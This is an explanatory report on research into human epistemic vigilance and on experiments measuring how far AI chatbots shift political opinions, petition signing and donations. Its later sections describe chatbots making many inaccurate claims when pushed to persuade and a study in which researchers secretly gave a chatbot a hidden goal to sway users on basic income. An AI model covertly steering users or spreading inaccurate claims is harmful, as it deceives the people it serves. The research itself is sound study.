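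**Competence.** Even small children prefer to learn from people who know what they are talking about. In a typical experiment, a child watches one person get things right and another get things wrong, then chooses which of them to believe about something new. Sperber and colleagues report that three-year-olds tend to choose the person with the better record. By age four, children can also predict that an incompetent person will be less reliable.

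**Goodwill.** Knowing that a speaker is corrupt can make people reason better. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which Copeland and colleagues showed people conclusions drawn from a made-up survey of a small town. Some conclusions came from a respected member of the community and others from a corrupt local politician. Participants were more likely to notice that a conclusion did not follow from the facts if it came from the politician. They accepted valid conclusions about equally often from either source, so they were not simply rejecting everything the politician said.

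The check on goodwill can fail when distrust affects some decisions but not others. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, an adult broke a promise to three- and four-year-olds. The children became less willing to share with her or wait for her, but just as many believed her about where to find something. This may have been sensible, because someone who breaks a promise is not necessarily ignorant or lying about other things.

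A good enough argument can overcome a strong intuition. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people feel sure that it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that in experiments with puzzles like this, people who had confidently given the wrong answer changed their minds quite easily when they heard the right argument.

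Political claims can rarely be proved that briefly. Sperber notes that listeners cannot check every argument thoroughly, so a persuader's argument only has to withstand the checking its audience is likely to do. An argument made of true but carefully chosen facts may withstand a lot of checking.

These experiments show that people have useful checks, but not whether those checks evolved or were learned. Children might learn from experience that some people are unreliable, and adults certainly learn to distrust car salesmen. The distinction matters more for predicting how people will respond to new tricks than to familiar ones, because habits learned by catching liars will not necessarily protect people from unfamiliar kinds of liars.

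### Why people miss so many lies

People are bad at recognising lies, though they might be expected to be good at it if humans evolved to avoid deception. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people correctly judged whether a statement was true 54% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements as true but only 47% of lies as lies. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better than anyone else, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*.

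With these figures, the model shows that this skill offers little protection. Suppose 20 of every 100 messages are lies, and a listener accepts 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. She gains 49 from the truths and loses 95 from the lies, so she would be better off not listening. If a filter has kept human communication going, it must be something other than watching people's faces.

Sperber and colleagues think their theory is compatible with people being poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behavior. Lying would be useless if liars gave themselves away, so selection should have made them good at hiding it. Sperber and colleagues think researchers should instead study how people adjust their trust to a speaker's interests and knowledge, which most lie-detection experiments leave out. For example, a buyer distrusts a salesman's praise of a car because the salesman wants to sell it, even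 if he shows no sign of lying.

The communication scholar Timothy Levine has a different explanation. His truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it might be false. They examine a message only if something, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction, makes them suspicious enough, and they go back to believing unless they find enough reason to reject it. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, concludes that people in this default state are right about honest messages and fooled by lies. On his theory, believing is still a good policy overall because most communication is honest, as in the first row of the table.

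Sperber and colleagues ask how people would notice a reason for suspicion if they were not already on the lookout for one. They also question an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues that seemed to show that people believe a statement before they assess it. Participants saw supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. If something distracted them while they were taking in the word FALSE, they tended to remember the definition as true. But they had no reason to care whether the definitions were true. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people did not accept them automatically.

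Another possibility is that people have no fixed default and make an educated guess when they lack better clues. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, call this the adaptive-lie-detector theory. However, in *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception*, people still leaned towards belief when they knew that the person in front of them would sometimes lie. They correctly identified 59% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

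All of the theories imply that people will usually believe a liar who seems competent, has no visible motive to lie and says nothing that contradicts what they know, so for most purposes it hardly matters which theory is right.

General suspicion does not help much. Stel and van Dijk report that people they had made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately, though Levine doubts their explanation. Mercier has cited a study by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting people were the best at judging whom to trust, perhaps because they had more practice. But *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports that a more recent large replication found no such advantage. Trusting people believed more of what they heard, whether or not it was true.

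People are much better at telling true news headlines from false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true headlines 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false ones. They made slightly larger errors by doubting true news than by believing false news, whereas people judging a speaker err more by believing lies. They told true from false about equally well whichever party a headline favoured, but were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other side.

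Headlines are easier to judge partly because many false ones are sensational or clash with what readers know, whereas a stranger's account of her weekend could easily be either true or false. The experiments also asked people to judge accuracy, which put them on their guard, and used false headlines that fact-checkers had caught. A plausible falsehood that nobody has investigated would probably fool more people.

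### Statements that become familiar

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have reproduced it many times. It is a problem for the theory of epistemic vigilance, because anyone with enough money can repeat a claim.

Trouche and colleagues seem to have found the effect by accident. When participants chose between a new number and one they had seen before, they gave the "stranger's" familiar number a weight of 39%. When both numbers were familiar, the weight fell to 26%. The two figures come from different groups of people, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. If it does, repetition made people less cautious but did not make them prefer the stranger's answer to their own.

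For most of human history, familiarity may have been a reasonable guide to whether a claim was true. In a small community, someone who heard a claim several times had probably heard it from several people, and somebody might have objected if it were false. A campaign can now create the same familiarity by showing one advert 20 times. But the field experiments suggest that familiarity alone wins few votes, at least when the opposing campaign is also repeating its message.

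### Fraud, cults and other successful deceptions

Fraud is the most obvious objection to the idea that people reliably resist costly requests from strangers. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including $5.7 billion to investment scams, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Many victims never report their losses, so the real total is higher.

But fraud can bring in a large total even if the average person is hard to fool. Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails and 100 people each send him $2,000. He makes $200,000, although 99.99% of his targets ignored him or saw through him. Sceptics can reasonably claim that nearly everyone resisted, but 100 people still sent a large sum to a stranger. The fraudster needed no new trick to find them. He only had to ask a million people, which no swindler could have done before modern communications. When a liar could reach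 only the few hundred people around him, evolution could have left a few people vulnerable without much harm.

Many expensive frauds also take time. In a romance scam, the victim may talk to the fraudster every day for months before the first request for money. By then the fraudster has become a trusted friend, and the checks that would have led the victim to refuse a stranger make the victim more likely to agree.

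Mercier himself once gave €20 to a well-dressed man who claimed to be a doctor and to be without his wallet. In his book, he compares the man to Samuel Thompson, who operated in New York and Philadelphia around 1850 and was the first person to be called a con man. Thompson greeted strangers like old acquaintances, complained that people no longer trusted each other, and asked whether the strangers would trust him with their watches. Some handed over their watches and never saw them again. Mercier thinks the victims did not fully believe Thompson but found it too awkward to call a respectable-looking man a thief.

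*Book Review*, from the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, uses this explanation against Mercier. The reviewer agrees that people are not naturally gullible but thinks Mercier underestimates how often self-interested deception works. Every society has rules of politeness and respect, and some people will exploit them. Someone who hands over his watch to avoid a scene loses it even if he didn't believe what he was told.

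The reviewer also thinks that vigilance may encourage more elaborate deception. The anthropologist Manvir Singh has argued that shamans compete to convince people that they can influence uncontrollable events such as illness. Because their audiences are not easily impressed, they have to put on more and more extraordinary performances. Secret societies and sorcerers have similarly gained power by claiming knowledge that outsiders could not check. These examples suggest that a vigilant audience can make deceivers more skilful without stopping them, though they do not show how common successful deception is.

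The two sides also disagree about what counts as persuasion. Mercier argues that people usually join cults because they like the members or want friendship and status, and adopt the doctrine afterwards. If so, members' belief in a ridiculous doctrine is weak evidence that someone talked them into it. But some members go on to give up their savings and their families, so their beliefs do not always remain harmless professions of loyalty. A recruiter who offers friendship first and doctrine later can avoid the scrutiny people give to arguments. This usually takes a lot of contact, however, so it is consistent with the claim that strangers have little power to persuade in a short conversation.

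### Old defences in new conditions

Barnes limited the evolutionary argument to short encounters with untrusted sources, and it is most convincing there, because the listener has a lot to lose, no track record to rely on and good reason to suspect the speaker's motives. Some people still fall for fraud, but a trick that worked on almost everyone would be surprising, because our ancestors met strangers with something to gain often enough for selection to favor resistance.

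In longer relationships, trust is supposed to lower people's guard, and it can survive the discovery of a lie. Sperber observes that people go on believing relatives, friends and politicians who they know have lied to them. He thinks this is often sensible, because someone who lied to avoid blame may still be honest about everything else and may know things that nobody else does. A manipulator who has become useful can therefore be caught lying occasionally and still be believed.

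Modern conditions also differ from those in which any defences evolved. According to Harkness, Mercier thinks people developed their sense of whom to trust by dealing with others face to face over a long time and testing what they heard against their own experience. Voters now get most of their political information from people they will never meet, about events they will never see. Mercier thinks this mostly leads people to reject too much, as when they refuse a vaccine that works.

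His interviewer compared the problem to junk food, which appeals to tastes that evolved when calories were scarce. Mercier replied that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more calories than they need, which is not bad given the temptation. But people become overweight by eating slightly too much each day. Similarly, defences that work well against any single message might do little against a slight bias in everything someone reads for ten years.

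People cannot protect themselves from manipulation by checking everything themselves. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues that academics should not become less trusting after two recent betrayals of trust, one involving hoax papers and the other a false identity on social media. Most knowledge depends on trust, he argues, and trying to ration trust could destroy it. He says people have to rely on their networks to filter out deception instead. If he is right, much of people's protection from manipulation comes from institutions rather than from evolved traits, and those institutions can be captured or decay.

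The hardest source for any evolved defence to guard against is one that is almost always reliable and fails only when the stakes are high. Suppose bad advice would harm a listener 999 times as much as good advice would help her. She should then follow advice only if the chance that it is good exceeds 99.9%. If her only evidence is the adviser's record, she would need to see about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the adviser's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Few people keep count, and most would trust an adviser fully long before then.

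Even 3,000 correct answers would be enough reason to trust the adviser only if the adviser were as honest about large matters as about small ones. A manipulator can tell the truth whenever little is at stake and lie once, about something important. Natural selection could have prepared people for this tactic only if their ancestors had faced it often enough to affect how many children they had.

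## How far conversational AI changes minds in experiments

In experiments, short chats with an AI changed people's views slightly about American presidential candidates and a good deal about policies. In some of these experiments, people knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Barnes's sceptics expected people to be safest from persuasion in roughly this situation, where the encounter is brief and the listener has no past experience with the source.

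Most of these experiments ask people to rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An effect of 10 points means the average answer moved a tenth of the scale, not that 10% of people changed sides. Researchers often call these points "percentage points", which makes them easy to confuse with shares of voters.

### Candidates

In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) on a scale from full preference for one candidate to full preference for the other. Because the two chatbots argued for opposing candidates, each accounts for only part of that gap. Conversations about policy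 were more persuasive than conversations about personality. In the policy conversations, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. The table shows the gap between people whose chatbots argued for opposing sides, first in their preference and then in how they said they would vote.

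| Election | Preference (100-point scale) | Would vote for the first candidate | Would vote for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris, Trump | 2.9 points | 3.1 pp | 2.2 pp |
| Canada: Carney, Poilievre | 10.0 points | 8.4 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Poland: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.9 points | 9.5 pp | 6.3 pp |

Voters' familiarity with the candidates may explain part of the difference. Trump had dominated American news for nine years, while Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki were new to electoral politics. But their opponents, Pierre Poilievre and Rafał Trzaskowski, were already well known. American voters may also be more firmly attached to their parties.

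AIhub estimates that the chatbots' effect on Trump voters was roughly four times that of traditional adverts in experiments from 2016 and 2020. But the American voting figures imply that each chatbot shifted the margin between the candidates by about 2.6 points, while in Broockman and Kalla's 2020 survey experiments, written messages about Biden shifted it by about 4 points and those about Trump by about 1.5. Both comparisons are rough because the samples and elections differed, but a conversation with AI may not be much more persuasive than a good written message when the subject is a famous politician.

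Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 voters without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against it (17.0 to 28.5). This fits the field experiments on canvassing and mail, which also found larger effects when voters had no party label to guide them.

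### Policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion on policies. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They had to stay for only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points.

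Conversation itself accounts for only part of this effect. In one experiment, talking to an AI was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and in another it was 52% more persuasive. So the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to learn what made them persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
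|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, but OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training. The software in the third row was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to recognise which replies tended to change minds. With this software, a small model that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an organisation would not need a leading laboratory's best model to persuade people.

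Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. These figures measure changes in opinion immediately after the conversation, on many issues that participants may seldom have thought about, so they do not transfer to presidential votes.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

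A fair comparison between conversational AI and advertising tests both in the same survey. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* for one policy, letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average.

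The chatbot was about one and a half times as persuasive as the video advert, which had an effect of 13.5 percentage points, but it also took up far more of people's time. The same kind of video would have a tiny effect in a real campaign, so much of the large effect in these experiments comes from the conditions. Participants were paid and attentive, the policy had no candidate attached, and the question came straight afterwards.

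The second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker because a fault in the survey replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from an earlier experiment instead. After adjusting for differences between the samples, they estimated the advert's effect at 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots' at 13.6 percentage points.

In November 2025 the researchers tested Grok 4 again alongside three newer models, this time without an advert for comparison. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 percentage points of people, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Claude also came first and Grok last in most of the earlier comparisons. All four models did better when arguing for the two policies than against them, but different people heard each side, so this does not show that AI is better at arguing for liberal positions.

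### Chatbots against human experts

People who argue for a living are a harder test for conversational AI than adverts, because they can respond to what someone says. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders in a 2026 study of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, British adults discussed one of ten policies with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

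Some of the human persuaders were the best of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. Others were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. There were also professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

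| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from. In the first two experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 points for the most persuasive individual human.

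The coaching lasted two four-hour sessions. Debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore had another version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day to bring the overall average to the target. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

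The AI's lead thus seems to depend on how much it can write, so it may not hold in every setting. People speak much faster than they type, so a debater or canvasser might do better aloud, although AI can speak too. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, which stopped people from using AI but also from sending arguments they had prepared. Online, though, typing speed still limits people, and campaigns don't have to slow their chatbots down to match.

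### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Waiting lists have doubled since 2015" counts as one, whether or not it is true, but "hospitals are important" does not.

1. Software reads each conversation and counts the claims. In the 2025 study, its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).
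2. Researchers average the counts for each version of the AI or group of humans. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 study made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12.
3. They compare these averages with how far each version or group moved people. Across 13 groups, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.
4. They check whether AI has any advantage left after allowing for the number of claims. It had none that they could detect.

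Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 an average gain of 0.30 points per claim. In the 2026 study, an increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per additional claim.

It is unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Slowing the AI changed the length and pace of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of the number of claims. Still, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was.

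Lin and colleagues tested how much facts matter by forbidding chatbots to use them. This cut the gap between opposing chatbots from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation. In their own experiments, telling models to use information had no overall benefit. It helped Claude but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. In their conversations, using more sources and numbers was unrelated to persuasion, but suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, was associated with larger changes.

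The causation in that last result may be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a next step to someone who already agrees. Similarly, it may cite more evidence when someone resists, which would hide any benefit of evidence. But the instruction itself was randomly assigned, so its failure is harder to dismiss. Claim density is the best available explanation for why AI was more persuasive than human experts on British policy questions. That explanation does not apply to all persuasion, and the most effective approach seems to vary with the model.

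### Whether people notice false claims

In the 2025 study, 81% of the AI's claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive methods tended to lower that share. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue using information, the share fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

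False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. In one test, a model that researchers told to make things up made slightly more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that chatbots make inaccurate claims because, when they have to supply a great many facts, they run out of good ones and start using worse ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, despite instructions to stay factual.

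Participants in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues barely noticed when their conversation partner made inaccurate claims. The researchers asked them how far the partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

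The correlation of 0.05 probably understates people's judgement a little, because someone can think a partner is mistaken without thinking they are lying. Errors in the automated fact-checking would also pull the correlation towards zero. Even so, a real ability to spot falsehoods should have produced a higher correlation.

This suggests that epistemic vigilance protects people less than some hope, but it does not refute the theory. According to Sperber and colleagues, people compare a claim with what they already know. Suppose a chatbot says that a bus scheme in Leeds cut car journeys by 12%, when the true figure is 4%. Most people know nothing about buses in Leeds, and both numbers sound reasonable, so they have nothing to check the claim against. They should reject a claim that buses cause cancer, but a persuader doesn't need such claims. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over human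 persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

People also remained somewhat cautious. After 15 minutes of one-sided argument, the average person had moved about an eighth of the scale. Like the people who moved only part of the way towards a stranger's estimate of life expectancy, they gave the new information some weight, but gave their old opinion more. But they seem to have discounted true claims as much as false ones.

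### Suspicion of the source

The other defence is to consider who is speaking. This was hard for participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, who did not know whether their partner was human. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that they were talking to an AI and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, that it would try to persuade them. The experiments in Canada and Poland still produced shifts of around 10 points.

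Labels saying whether an AI or a human wrote an argument also have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) told some readers that an AI had written a policy message, told others that a human had, and told the rest nothing. In the 2025 preprint, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much opinions changed.

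Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when the label credited an AI instead of a human, although a low rating doesn't show that people resisted the argument. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in what a generated image seemed to show by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That makes sense because a photograph's value as evidence, unlike an argument's soundness, depends on how it was made.

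In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) reports experiments by Louise Lu, Adam Duhachek and Zakary Tormala in which everyone read the same arguments against their own position. Those who thought an AI had written the arguments were more open to the other side, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

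If seeming neutral helps an AI persuade, it should persuade less when people think it is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). Their 2,144 participants were Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct them, some read a warning that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest version also showed the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

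People's agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%). The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the warning also wrote more and argued back more, as would be expected if they were wary of a partisan source.

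People therefore discount a source when they have a specific reason to distrust it. A warning that the AI is on the other side gives them one, but learning that an AI wrote the message apparently doesn't. Even with the warning, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. In this experiment, the distrust also made people less receptive to corrections, because the chatbot was arguing for the expert view. The warning also made people less willing to have such a conversation again, which may matter more in practice.

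### The Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, proposes a reason why ordinary vigilance might fail against AI. He starts from the cues people use to judge each other. Someone who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, someone who takes trouble over another person's problem usually cares, and someone with nothing to gain has less reason to lie.

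AI systems are fluent and helpful, and seem disinterested, but none of these traits takes effort to produce. A model generates falsehoods as fluently as truths. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals". They are real features of the system, but people cannot infer from them what they could infer from the same traits in a person. Unlike a salesman, a chatbot has no visible commission to put people on their guard, although the company that runs it may well have an interest in what its users believe.

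Maynard offers this as a hypothesis. He limits it to systems designed to be helpful and leaves aside deliberate manipulation. He also speculates that intellectually sophisticated people may be more vulnerable than others.

The experiments give some support to the idea that AI persuades because people trust it, but not to the idea that it has a special way past human defences. Lu and colleagues' readers did see AI as disinterested, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made the AI less persuasive by attacking that impression. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, though only in an exploratory analysis. If AI had a special way past human defences, the slowed AI should still have beaten the debaters, but it only tied with them, and the number of claims explained all of AI's advantage. Those participants didn't know they were talking to an AI, so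 the result is evidence against a special power in its prose, but not against the possibility that people misplace their trust in a familiar assistant.

Maynard himself notes that vigilance is partly learned, and that people became warier of advertising over the twentieth century. They might learn to be wary of fluent AI too. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that in her studies AI had a harder time persuading people who knew more about how it works.

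### Knowing the listener

Barnes expected much of AI's power to come from tailoring arguments to each person. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. They gave the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included details such as age and party, and used those details to select the most promising replies. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

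Lin and colleagues removed personalisation from some of their Polish conversations. The gap between opposing chatbots shrank by 1.6 points out of 9.9. That drop could easily be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than half the effect.

These experiments don't show that tailoring is useless. Even a chatbot given no information about someone can answer their particular objections, so the experiments measure only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. They also provide little evidence about an assistant that has talked with someone for a year. A questionnaire might show that a woman is 45 and votes Conservative, but not that her brother lost his job in March or which of last week's arguments annoyed her.

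### Signatures and donations

Claim density predicts people's stated opinions but apparently not their actions. In experiments with real petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

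The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained most signatures. To find out why, the researchers asked people how much they had learned. In the first experiment, versions that people said taught them more increased support for the petition much more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not get more signatures (−0.15). The second experiment compared eight strategies. Informing people about the issue raised the share of people who acted by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping them plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods.

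The choice of strategy affected signatures less than opinions. Every strategy gained a substantial number of signatures, but some barely changed support for the petition. A campaign that wants action from people who already sympathise may find it harder to get them into the conversation than to decide what to say.

In the fourth and last experiment of the contest between AI and human experts, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, which is a different kind of information from arguments about an issue.

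The donations were real, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers were also typing to strangers instead of standing in front of them. The result shows that AI's advantage can extend beyond opinions to behaviour, but it doesn't show that AI would triple a charity's income.

### What remains months later

In two studies, a sizeable part of the effect lasted for a month. In the 2025 policy study, 36% to 42% of it remained. For the American candidates, about 34% remained after 41 days, according to the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025). The effects of television adverts fade much faster, with a half-life of days.

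The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants did with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

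About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but the remaining effect is probably real, because about two-thirds of the participants took part and people who had talked to AI were no more likely to return than the rest. If the effect had kept halving at the first month's pace, almost nothing would have been left, which suggests that a few people changed their minds lastingly while most drifted back. Hill and colleagues saw a similar pattern in campaign adverts, over weeks instead of months.

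A lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants were only saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. But 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is a modest change for a median of 14 minutes of someone's full attention. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, so that most of the effect would remain when people voted, or it could talk to the same people repeatedly. These experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would tire of them.

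## Whether AI persuasion works in ordinary use

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for other things. The researchers gave participants a working chatbot to use as they liked, and secretly instructed it to try to change some participants' minds about basic income.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden goal

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the chatbot was an ordinary assistant that could search the web, read files and talk aloud. Participants earned money for tasks such as planning a trip, and could import their preferences from the AI they already used. Their average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August, the researchers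 randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly argued against their view of basic income | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against their view of basic income |

The stealth instruction let the chatbot make its case only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then only once, in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

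The stealth group moved 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD shift from the single open conversation. The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no effect and no sign of one building up.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Participants in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

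The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned the topic. When it was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. Only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, though the figure was about half among those who completed the final survey.

The people the stealth message reached also moved very little, with a complier effect of only 0.068 SD. If they had moved as far as the people who had the open conversation, the average effect across the whole stealth group would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), five times the observed effect. Failing to reach people therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the message's weaker effect on those it reached explains a factor of about five. On these figures the weaker effect mattered more, although Velez and colleagues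 put more emphasis on how rarely persuasive conversations occur.

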